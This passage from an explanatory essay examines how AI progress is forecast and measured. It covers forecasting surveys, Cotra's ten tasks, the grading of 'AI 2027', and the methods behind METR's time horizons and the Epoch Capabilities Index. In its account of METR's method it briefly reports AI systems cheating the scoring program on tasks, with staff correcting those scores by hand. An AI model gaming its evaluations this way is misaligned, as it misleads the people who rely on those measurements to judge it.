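With the question on biological and similar threats included, it is

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

The first score is good, and the second is slightly worse than a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question. Whether the forecasters look skilled depends on one ruling, as it did with the 32 milestones of the 2016 survey.

Eli Lifland was in charge of the rulings and chose the scoring method, so he kept his own forecasts off the leaderboard and disclosed this. This was sensible, although three of his colleagues competed under their own names and finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. A rule in the original question would have been a better safeguard. For example, it could have said that if OpenAI changed its framework, outside experts would apply the 2023 wording to the newest model. That would also have saved the persuasion question.

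### New questions for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey in January 2026, with questions about benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up AI developers' work. The prediction site Manifold has markets that match some of the questions, and their wording suggests that the organisers learned from 2025.

Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* is a forecasting question about how quickly AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, will double. If METR, the research organisation that measures time horizons, replaces its set of tasks, the new set will count as long as it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty" for tasks of the same length. The question can therefore still be resolved after a change of tasks, though a judge has to decide whether the difficulty is comparable.

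The question on public opinion now uses YouGov polls about whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* takes the percentage of people who think the benefits greatly or somewhat outweigh the drawbacks and subtracts the percentage who think the reverse. If 35% favour the benefits and 50% the drawbacks, the result is −15 points. The rules also list acceptable wordings of the poll question. This measure can rise or fall a long way, unlike the share of people who call technology the country's most important problem, which had stayed below 1%. But it measures what people think of AI rather than how much they think about it, so it can't be used to check whether the change that respondents predicted for 2025 came a year later.

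### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which consists of about 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. Because the panel is fixed, the institute can ask the same people a question again and see whether they have changed their minds.

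One question in the panel's eighth round, which was open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was about the longest time horizon AI would reach at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters, and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

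On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It covered 84% of the rise that the median expert expected by December, and had already passed the public's forecast. It also made the medians harder to interpret, because people who answered in the last three days may have known the result. AI Digest had the same problem with o3, and published the forecasts from before and after the announcement separately. Any survey that stays open for three weeks needs a plan for this, since AI companies now release new models so often.

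The institute wants to score its forecasters, but nobody can measure objectively whether progress in AI was "rapid". In 2025 it therefore described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked respondents to predict what percentage of panellists would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress.

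The institute first reported this as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and they were right. Suppose a forecaster thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. If it happens, 85% of the panel will recognise it, and if it doesn't, 16% will choose that scenario anyway. The expected share is

0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.16 ≈ 23%

Another forecaster may think rapid progress has a 25% chance and expect the panel to be nearly unanimous, with 90% choosing the scenario if it happens and 1% if it doesn't. That also gives an expected share of about 23%. The two forecasters have very different beliefs about AI, but they give the same answer because they also differ about the panel.

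The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores these answers by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible shares. If it used absolute error, the first forecaster should answer 16%, because that outcome is far more likely. Few people work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering as if the question were about the chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording of its report but could not find out how many others had done the same.

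Asking about the panel's future opinion gives forecasters something definite to predict and lets the institute reward accuracy. The best suggestion from the readers was to ask both how likely each scenario is and how the panel will vote. The institute could then score the second answer and still learn from the first what people believe.

The choice of scenarios attracted criticism too. Even the "slow" one includes AI that can do roughly half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs and household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less had to choose it anyway. A report author replied that "best matching" covers such cases, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Each scenario also combines abilities that may not arrive together. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, which is hard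 to reconcile with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the household robots that can load a dishwasher have not yet arrived. The 2030 panellists may have to decide which of these abilities matters more.

The report on the eighth round contains a similar slip. Its heading reads that most experts expect AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050. The question was when a majority of panellists would agree that AGI exists, under a definition that requires AI to outperform nearly all professionals at most non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The 2050 date is also conditional on this happening before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it does not pass 50% until around 2057.

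Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a related complaint about the fifth round, which covered when AI would match superforecasters. It argues that the institute's summary made the superforecasters sound much more confident in AI than the full report did. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the complaint fits the pattern.

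The panel's concrete questions are easier to check. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in November 2026. If the chance were the same every year, the forecast would imply about an 8% chance by then, and less if the experts expected most of the progress to come later. Because the question required only substantial assistance, it can be resolved without settling the dispute over Levent Alpöge's steering.

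### Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra's January post in Planned Obsolescence contains ten predictions for the end of 2026, arranged in five pairs. Each pair has a task that she thought AI had an 80% chance of managing and a harder task of the same kind that she gave a 20% chance. Dafoe prefers targets with a probability near 50%, but a pair can tell observers more than a single target. If AI manages the easier task and fails at the harder one, they know its ability lies roughly between the two.

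Cotra scored the predictions early, in an August post in Planned Obsolescence.

| Kind of task | 80% likely | State in August | 20% likely | State in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
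| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Making games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make a ten-hour text game as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal or conference | Unclear |

Cotra's probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year (four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones). By August, only two were clearly done. A generous judge would also count the visual novel, the birthday party and the paper, for a total of five with more than four months left.

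The prediction about the paper shows that what is written down as one task can turn out to be two, in this case solving the mathematics and explaining it. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with computer-checked proofs, so Cotra at first considered the prediction beaten. Several people then told her that AI could not explain such results well enough to write the paper by itself. She decided that AI had met the prediction "in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics. Her reading may well be right, but it depends on her memory of what she meant in January.

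Another task's wording changed between the two posts. In January, AI had to match "a top player" at *Slay the Spire 2*. The August post quotes the task as matching a top player who has been playing for 50 hours, which is easier. AI fell far short of both standards, so the change didn't affect the score, but it shows why people should grade from a saved copy of the original wording.

Cotra had two AI models, Fable and Sol, help with the scoring. AI judges can search quickly, but a person still has to ask for the evidence behind their answers. The two models gave different answers on the birthday party, and Fable's was that AI had probably already organised one somewhere without anyone documenting it. Fable also initially answered that AI had made the four-minute film, but when Cotra had the models look for the best examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

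She concluded that AI was reaching these tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Ten predictions are too few to support much precision. Even if each of the easier tasks had an independent 80% chance, AI would manage exactly four of the five only 41% of the time, all five 33% of the time, and three or fewer 26% of the time.

Cotra chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she thinks this also makes them easier for AI. Training works best when a computer can check the answer, which is also when a forecast is simplest to settle. Clear resolution criteria may therefore tilt a list towards tasks on which AI improves quickly. Planning a wedding helps balance the list because it requires weeks of dealing with caterers, guests and photographers, but it is harder to check. Cotra judged that AI had not yet done this mainly because she thought she would have heard of the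 first wedding planned entirely by AI.

In January, Cotra also forecast that the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate would rise from just under five hours to 24 hours by December. Less than two months later, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) described her forecasts for software engineering as "much too conservative".

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published its scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. The scenario describes month by month how a fictional company automates its programming and then its research, and builds AI far beyond human ability by the end of 2027. It gives figures for benchmark scores, computing power, revenue and other quantities, so readers can check whether real progress is as fast as in the scenario.

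In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expressed actual progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. If a change takes 18 months and the scenario allowed 12, the pace is 12/18, or 67%. They estimated the overall pace for 2025 at roughly 65% and judged most of the scenario's qualitative descriptions to be on schedule.

The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. Because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concern computing power, they averaged within each category first and then across categories. A simple average of all the predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They argue, reasonably, that computing power is a weaker indicator of how fast AI is advancing than other measures. But the choice matters, because a milestone two years into the scenario would arrive after 37 months at a 65% pace and after 29 months at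 84%. Publishing the weights with the scenario would have prevented any suspicion that the weights were chosen to get a particular answer.

The scenario's predictions varied widely in accuracy. It had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October rather than the predicted June.

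Progress on the time horizon ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The corrected path is probably a better guide to what the forecasters believed. A strict grader would still use the published curve, because readers saw it before the results came in.

The prediction about *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up work on AI software, did badly for a different reason. After publishing the scenario, the AI Futures Project learned of an experiment in which experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI tools, and it lowered its estimate of uplift at the start of 2025. Its estimate for the end of the year was about the same as its original estimate for the start, so uplift seemed to have made almost no progress along the scenario's path,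 though the group thinks it rose a good deal during 2025. In a reply to a reader, the group says that this arguably makes the grade too harsh. An outdated starting value caused a similar problem for the revenue forecasts in the AI Digest survey.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that the pace had risen to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. Part of the rise may be real, but the set of predictions had also changed. The update removed the computing predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been much slower than predicted. It also split uplift into two measures and left out a Chinese company's computing power for lack of data. Dropping old predictions makes sense when estimating the current pace, but it means the new figure isn't comparable with the 65%. Grading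 the same set both times, alongside the updated one, would have shown how much of the rise came from faster AI progress.

The scenario's largest numerical error in the August grading was again about public concern. Lifland and colleagues wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier even though the survey figure had not moved. In reply, a reader attributed that impression to the sort of people the forecasters talk to, and put more trust in the survey. One of the forecasters agreed that outsiders with no other information should also trust the survey more.

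The same forecaster passed on another suggestion, to leave public concern out of the calculation because the pace of AI progress doesn't depend on whether the public notices it. This is a good argument, but it would have been just as good in April 2025. Dropping the measure in August 2026 would remove the scenario's worst result and bring the group's predicted dates forward. The scenario still has more than a year to run, so the group could write down now which measures will count towards the pace in the remaining gradings.

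## METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The graders of *AI 2027* had to decide how much each of 15 predictions should count. METR and Epoch AI each publish a single continuous scale instead. METR's scale scores a system by the length of the tasks it can do. Epoch AI's *capability index* is one number for a system's general ability, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. Neither scale has a threshold that someone could change after a system reaches it.

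METR's chart is widely shared. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project calling METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. It also quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said the measure introduced many people to the case that AI will matter a great deal. People who post the chart often take it to mean that AI will soon replace many office workers, a much stronger claim than METR makes.

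### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which starts with a collection of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program can check the result of each task.

METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These people average about five years of relevant experience. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). When METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while checking the task for faults.

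Next, METR tries the AI system on a small separate set of tasks to choose a suitable scaffold and fix any technical problems. It then runs the system six times on every task in the main set. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports about eight runs per task for the original study. Staff look for runs in which the system cheated the scoring program and change those scores by hand. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

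Finally, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to show how an AI model's chance of completing a task falls as the logarithm of the time humans need for it rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose METR ran a system 20 times at each of five task lengths, with these results:

| Human time | Successes out of 20 | Success rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
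| 4 minutes | 18 | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 16 minutes | 15 | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 64 minutes | 10 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 256 minutes | 5 | 25% | 1 to 3 |
| 1,024 minutes | 2 | 10% | 1 to 9 |

Each time the tasks get four times longer, the odds fall to a third. A logistic curve has exactly this pattern, so it passes through all five points:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/64)^0.79)

Here t is the human time in minutes, and 0.79 is log 3 divided by log 4. At t = 64 the chance of success is one half, so the 50% horizon is 64 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which the curve reaches at about 11 minutes. The same 100 runs therefore give a headline figure of either 64 minutes or about 11, depending on which success rate the writer chooses.

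METR publishes both horizons. It does not publish one for 99% success because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI systems usually finish much faster. An AI's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length clearly matters a great deal.

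### How the Epoch index combines benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses scores on whole benchmarks rather than single tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind this approach:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the ability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A benchmark has a steep slope if its tasks are all about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a small range of ability.

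A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit all the available scores. Since only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI therefore set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 when it launched the index in 2025.

For example, take two benchmarks with a slope of 0.1, one with a difficulty of 130 and the other with a difficulty of 160.

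| Model's ability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50.0% | 4.7% |
| 150 | 88.1% | 26.9% |
| 169 | 98.0% | 71.1% |
| 174 | 98.8% | 80.2% |

A system with an ability of 174 scores nine percentage points higher than one with an ability of 169 on the harder benchmark, but less than one point higher on the easier one. The model also allows comparisons between systems that have never taken the same benchmark. If one system scores 88.1% on the easier benchmark and another scores 26.9% on the harder one, both have an ability of 150. This comparison is possible only because other systems took both benchmarks, and their scores show that one is harder.

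The index has an advantage over a simple average of scores. Adding an easy benchmark would raise every system's average, but in the index the new benchmark mostly just gets a low difficulty estimate, and the systems' estimated abilities stay about the same.

Epoch AI reported in its newsletter of 11 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. A few days later, Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a gain of that size is enough to take a system from 50% to 80%. Hong's tests of everyday work showed that a high score on the index doesn't guarantee reliable office work.

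Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully capture a system's abilities. They used one because it was the simplest version of an approach few people had tested. A single number loses little information if systems improve at everything together, but it is a poor summary of a system that is excellent at mathematics and bad at reading images.

### How tasks and benchmarks get in

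METR draws its tasks from the machine-learning problems of RE-Bench, a larger set called HCAST, and some short software tasks it wrote for the purpose. Each task must test skills useful for research or software engineering, have clear instructions and an automatic score, and pass METR's quality checks.

These conditions exclude bad tasks but don't determine which good ones to include, or in what proportions. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that METR updated its task pool without "a rigid selection criteria". People also have to decide whether a task is confusing, or whether a system that found an unexpected way to score well was cheating.

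METR also chooses which AI systems to test. Its capacity is limited, so it gives priority to evaluations that people use to assess the risks of autonomous AI, though it sometimes tests a model out of curiosity. In August 2026, its list of recent models without a published horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR's policy is to publish an estimate for any public model once it can stand behind the estimate. This is a good safeguard against hiding unwelcome results, but the missing models still leave gaps in the trend.

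The equation behind the Epoch index requires only that benchmarks overlap, meaning that some of the systems tested on each one also have scores on others. It doesn't determine which benchmarks to include, so someone has to decide whether to use a test with known faults, such as SWE-bench Verified. The available scores may also be a biased selection. If a company publishes results only on the benchmarks where its model does unusually well for its general ability, and nobody else runs the others, the model's index score will be too high.

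### When systems outgrew the tasks

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, using 170 tasks. Only 14 of these would take a person eight hours or more. In January 2026 it released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Of these, 31 would take a person at least eight hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the other 26.

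METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It gives both figures for these seven:

| Model | Horizon in version 1.0 (minutes) | Horizon in version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
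| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Estimated time horizons fell for the oldest models and rose for the newer ones, which made the trend steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two trends cover mostly the same AI systems. METR describes this 20% reduction in doubling time as 20% faster progress, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26%. The implied growth in time horizon rose from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

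METR attributes the changes mainly to the new mix of tasks and to random variation between runs. It also switched to different software for running the tests, which it thinks had a smaller effect. When it ran the old tasks with the new software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270, so a single model's results can vary quite a lot.

The extra tasks made the estimates more precise. The top of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate in version 1.0 to 2.3 times in version 1.1. But this improvement did not last. According to Planned Obsolescence, METR soon afterwards estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

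Suppose a much better system is tested on tasks of up to 16 hours and, as in the worked example, its odds of success fall to a third whenever tasks get four times longer. If it succeeds in 14 of 20 runs at 16 hours, its 50% horizon is about 47 hours. If it succeeds in 16, the horizon is about 92 hours. Two more successes nearly double the result because METR has no tasks longer than 16 hours to show where the system's success rate falls to 50%.

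Choices in the analysis also matter more when few tasks are hard enough to challenge the models being measured. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in its use of regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following noisy data too closely. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

Writing longer tasks is an obvious solution, but it is expensive. METR would need 4,800 hours of skilled work to time three people on each of 40 tasks that last 40 hours each, and some of those attempts would fail.

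On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with results on longer and more varied tasks. It put the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time was about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth per year. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or outperformed the skilled people METR had tested.

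METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgement, and they were weaker at these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably an evaluation can be competent without being useful to METR.

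The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the models' weaknesses. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the METR report, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. METR can count how often a program passes its tests, but a rating of "borderline above the bar" depends on where its staff set the bar, and they could set it higher as they get used to better models. To guard against this, METR could mix old and new answers and have staff mark them without knowing which model wrote each one.

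### Why a revised test needs shared systems

Measuring a trend across two versions of a test requires running some systems on both. Suppose system A has a horizon of 60 minutes on the old version, and a newer system B has a horizon of 180 minutes on the revised one. B may have three times the horizon of A, or the revised version may give higher figures for the same system. Running A on the revised version shows how much each contributes to the difference. If A's horizon is 90 minutes on the revised version, the revision accounts for a factor of 1.5 and B's real advantage is a factor of two.

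A single shared system is not enough if the revision affects weak and strong systems differently. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, therefore fitted a line to seven systems that METR had measured on both versions:

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon)

If β is 1, the revision multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Costa estimated β at 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. At that value, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, and an old doubling time of 165 days becomes 165/1.206, or about 137 days, which is close to the 131 days METR found.

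The evidence for this stretch is fairly weak. Fitting the same kind of line to the seven models in METR's comparison gives a β of about 1.26. Without the two versions of GPT-4, β falls to about 1.03, which is almost a pure shift. Costa checked the result by removing one system at a time, and β stayed between 1.126 and 1.275. But that check can miss a problem caused by two similar systems, since removing one leaves the other in place. The revision may have changed the distance between GPT-4 and later models without much affecting comparisons among the later ones.

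Costa acknowledges that with seven systems, an analyst has an 80% chance of detecting a stretch only if β differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would require about 31 shared systems, if the noise and the spread of abilities stayed the same. Costa's records contain METR horizons for only 26 systems.

Costa also compared the multiple-choice exam MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a version with harder questions and more answer options, using six systems that had taken both. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.976 using log-odds, 1.312 using percentages and 1.984 using logarithms of the percentages. An analyst could therefore report either a pure shift (a slope of about 1) or a large stretch from the same data, depending on the scale. Detecting a 10% departure from a slope of 1 on the log-odds scale would take about 23 systems.

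Careful planning would reduce these numbers. Testing a few very weak and very strong systems gives more information about a stretch than testing many systems of similar ability. The systems also have to remain available. METR could not rerun some old models because the companies had withdrawn them. Costa recommends setting up a standing panel of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and keep, and retesting it at every revision.

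### Costa's audit of the public record

Costa compared the versions as part of a larger audit. Costa had set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, but found that the data could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions, and published an account of the gaps instead.

The plan was to relate a system's *training compute*, the number of calculations used to train it, to its time horizon. If the two had a stable relationship, a forecast of computing power could be used to forecast ability. Costa collected records on 62 systems up to 12 August 2026, but only seven had figures for both training compute and time horizon.

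| Type of system | Number | Training compute known | METR horizon known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

The gaps follow a pattern. Training compute was missing for every closed system released in 2026, a group that includes the most capable systems. An analyst who treats these gaps as random is assuming something about why companies stopped publishing the information.

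Horizons for open-weight systems are missing entirely, partly because METR changed versions of its test. METR's update log shows that it measured several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. But Costa used version 1.1, for which METR had re-estimated horizons for fewer than half of its earlier models. In improving its test, METR seems to have removed some of the links that a forecaster would need.

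Costa also found that METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record, or 73%. These measurements share tasks, methods and possible errors, so they are not 52 independent confirmations of a trend. The 73% figure probably overstates METR's dominance a little, because Costa recorded horizons at both 50% and 80% success, and 52 is exactly twice the number of systems with a METR horizon. Counting each system once would give METR 26 of 45 results, or 58%, which is still a large share for one organisation. METR has since also become an important source on the speed of research inside an AI company, through its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

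Costa selected the 62 systems for this audit, so its percentages describe the sample and not all AI systems. The missing data rule out forecasts based on training compute, but Costa accepts that a forecast based on release dates can still be useful. METR's trend is a forecast of this kind.

Costa wants anyone making a dated forecast to state the exact target, the benchmark version and how it connects to earlier versions, the system's tools and budget, and how far the sources depend on each other. The forecaster should also specify a test of the method against past data. Most of these could go into a preregistration form like the one Hofman and colleagues proposed, though their form doesn't cover links between benchmark versions.

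### Does human time measure difficulty?

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects to every claim that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall. Such claims need a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each extra degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature, and Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability provides one.

There is evidence that hours have the same problem as points on an exam, even though they look like a better unit. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both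 are tenfold increases.

GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 60 minutes, so the trend since 2023 includes this easy stretch. Some of the growth in those years may reflect the choice of human time as a unit. For longer tasks, Fithian found a relationship close to the one METR assumes. That is reassuring about the recent trend, although there are few long tasks to test it on.

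METR's human times are also uncertain. METR thinks they are probably too long for an expert, because the people it hires have little background knowledge of the task. Their times are closer to those of a new employee or a freelancer than to those of someone who has worked on the project for years. But METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes a task look quicker than it is if many people fail.

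*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for such problems. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

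The doubling time is more robust because a consistent error changes every horizon by the same factor. If all human times are double what they should be, every horizon is doubled too, and the error cancels in the ratio of a later horizon to an earlier one. An error that grows with the length of the task would not cancel. For example, METR may have found faster people for its hardest tasks and so recorded 8 hours for a job that would take a typical expert 16. Recent horizons would then be too short, and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

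The most common objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. In METR's original study, AI did worse on messier tasks. In later work, its performance fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. METR also warns that horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that AI can do a typical employee's job for a day.

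Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference. OpenAI and Google have published data on how well their models do tasks from their own employees. Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch index into estimated METR horizons and compared these with the companies' data. At 80% success, the estimated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

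This comparison has problems. The METR horizons were converted from another scale, and many of them lie in a range where METR has few tasks. Some employees' requests may also be impossible, an objection that Naam discusses. If 15% of the tasks at every length were impossible, the system in the worked example would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would fall from 11 minutes to about 2, even though its ability had not changed. Its 50% horizon would fall by a much smaller proportion, from 64 minutes to 41.

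Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. A constant share of impossible requests would not explain the slower growth. But employees may have given the models harder work as the models improved, which is the self-pollution Steve Newman found in his own milestones. A company could check this by saving a random sample of old requests and running every new model on them. Until someone does, Naam's figures are good evidence that METR's horizons do not apply directly to ordinary work, and weaker evidence that progress on such work is slow.

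### How far a scale keeps preference out

A continuous scale prevents some ways of choosing milestones to suit one's views. Someone who reports METR's time horizons can't list only the tasks that AI has recently mastered, because every task in the set counts. They also can't declare that a two-hour task no longer requires intelligence once a machine can do it.

But writers can still choose where a trend begins. METR's announcement of version 1.1 contains three doubling times from almost the same data.

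| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

A forecaster may have a good reason to start the trend in 2024, such as a change in how companies train their models. But choosing a start date after seeing all three figures is much like choosing the best of twenty benchmarks. A forecaster who plans to extend the trend should name the start date before the next results come out, or report all three figures.

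The choice of tasks has a less visible effect. Suppose an index covers 16 benchmarks with equal slopes, and most scores lie in the middle of the range, so that a system's index score is roughly its average ability across them. One system has an ability of 170 in mathematics and coding but 140 in everything else, while another has 155 in everything. The first system scores about 162 and leads if 12 of the benchmarks test mathematics and coding, ties at 155 if eight do, and trails with about 148 if only four do. The people who run such an index could therefore determine which system leads by choosing the benchmarks, even if they apply their formula correctly.

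Some evidence suggests that today's scales lean towards such fields. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have targeted these fields, where answers are easy to check, and METR also requires the tasks in its main set to be easy to check. As with Cotra's ten tasks, the selection rule and the companies' training methods therefore favour the same kind of work, even if no one prefers a fast trend.

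METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different time horizons. This suggests that the choice of field affects the length of the horizon more than its growth rate. But most of the fields METR could compare already had benchmarks, so they may share the same bias.

METR publishes its data and analysis code, which allowed Fithian and ErnestScribbler to question its choice of curve and treatment of human times. But outsiders cannot use that data to learn what the trend would have been with tasks that nobody wrote. Before it next revises its task suite, METR could publish a rule for selecting tasks that sets the share from each field and the range of lengths. It could then run the same open-weight models on the old and new suites and report how much of the change in the trend came from the new tasks.

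## Company thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research

A *capability threshold* is a level of ability that an AI company names in advance and that should trigger safety measures, such as tighter security against theft of the model, once AI reaches it. By contrast, no one has to act on a change in METR's time horizon or the Epoch index. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies agreed to set capability thresholds for severe risks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by METR, which found such thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies.

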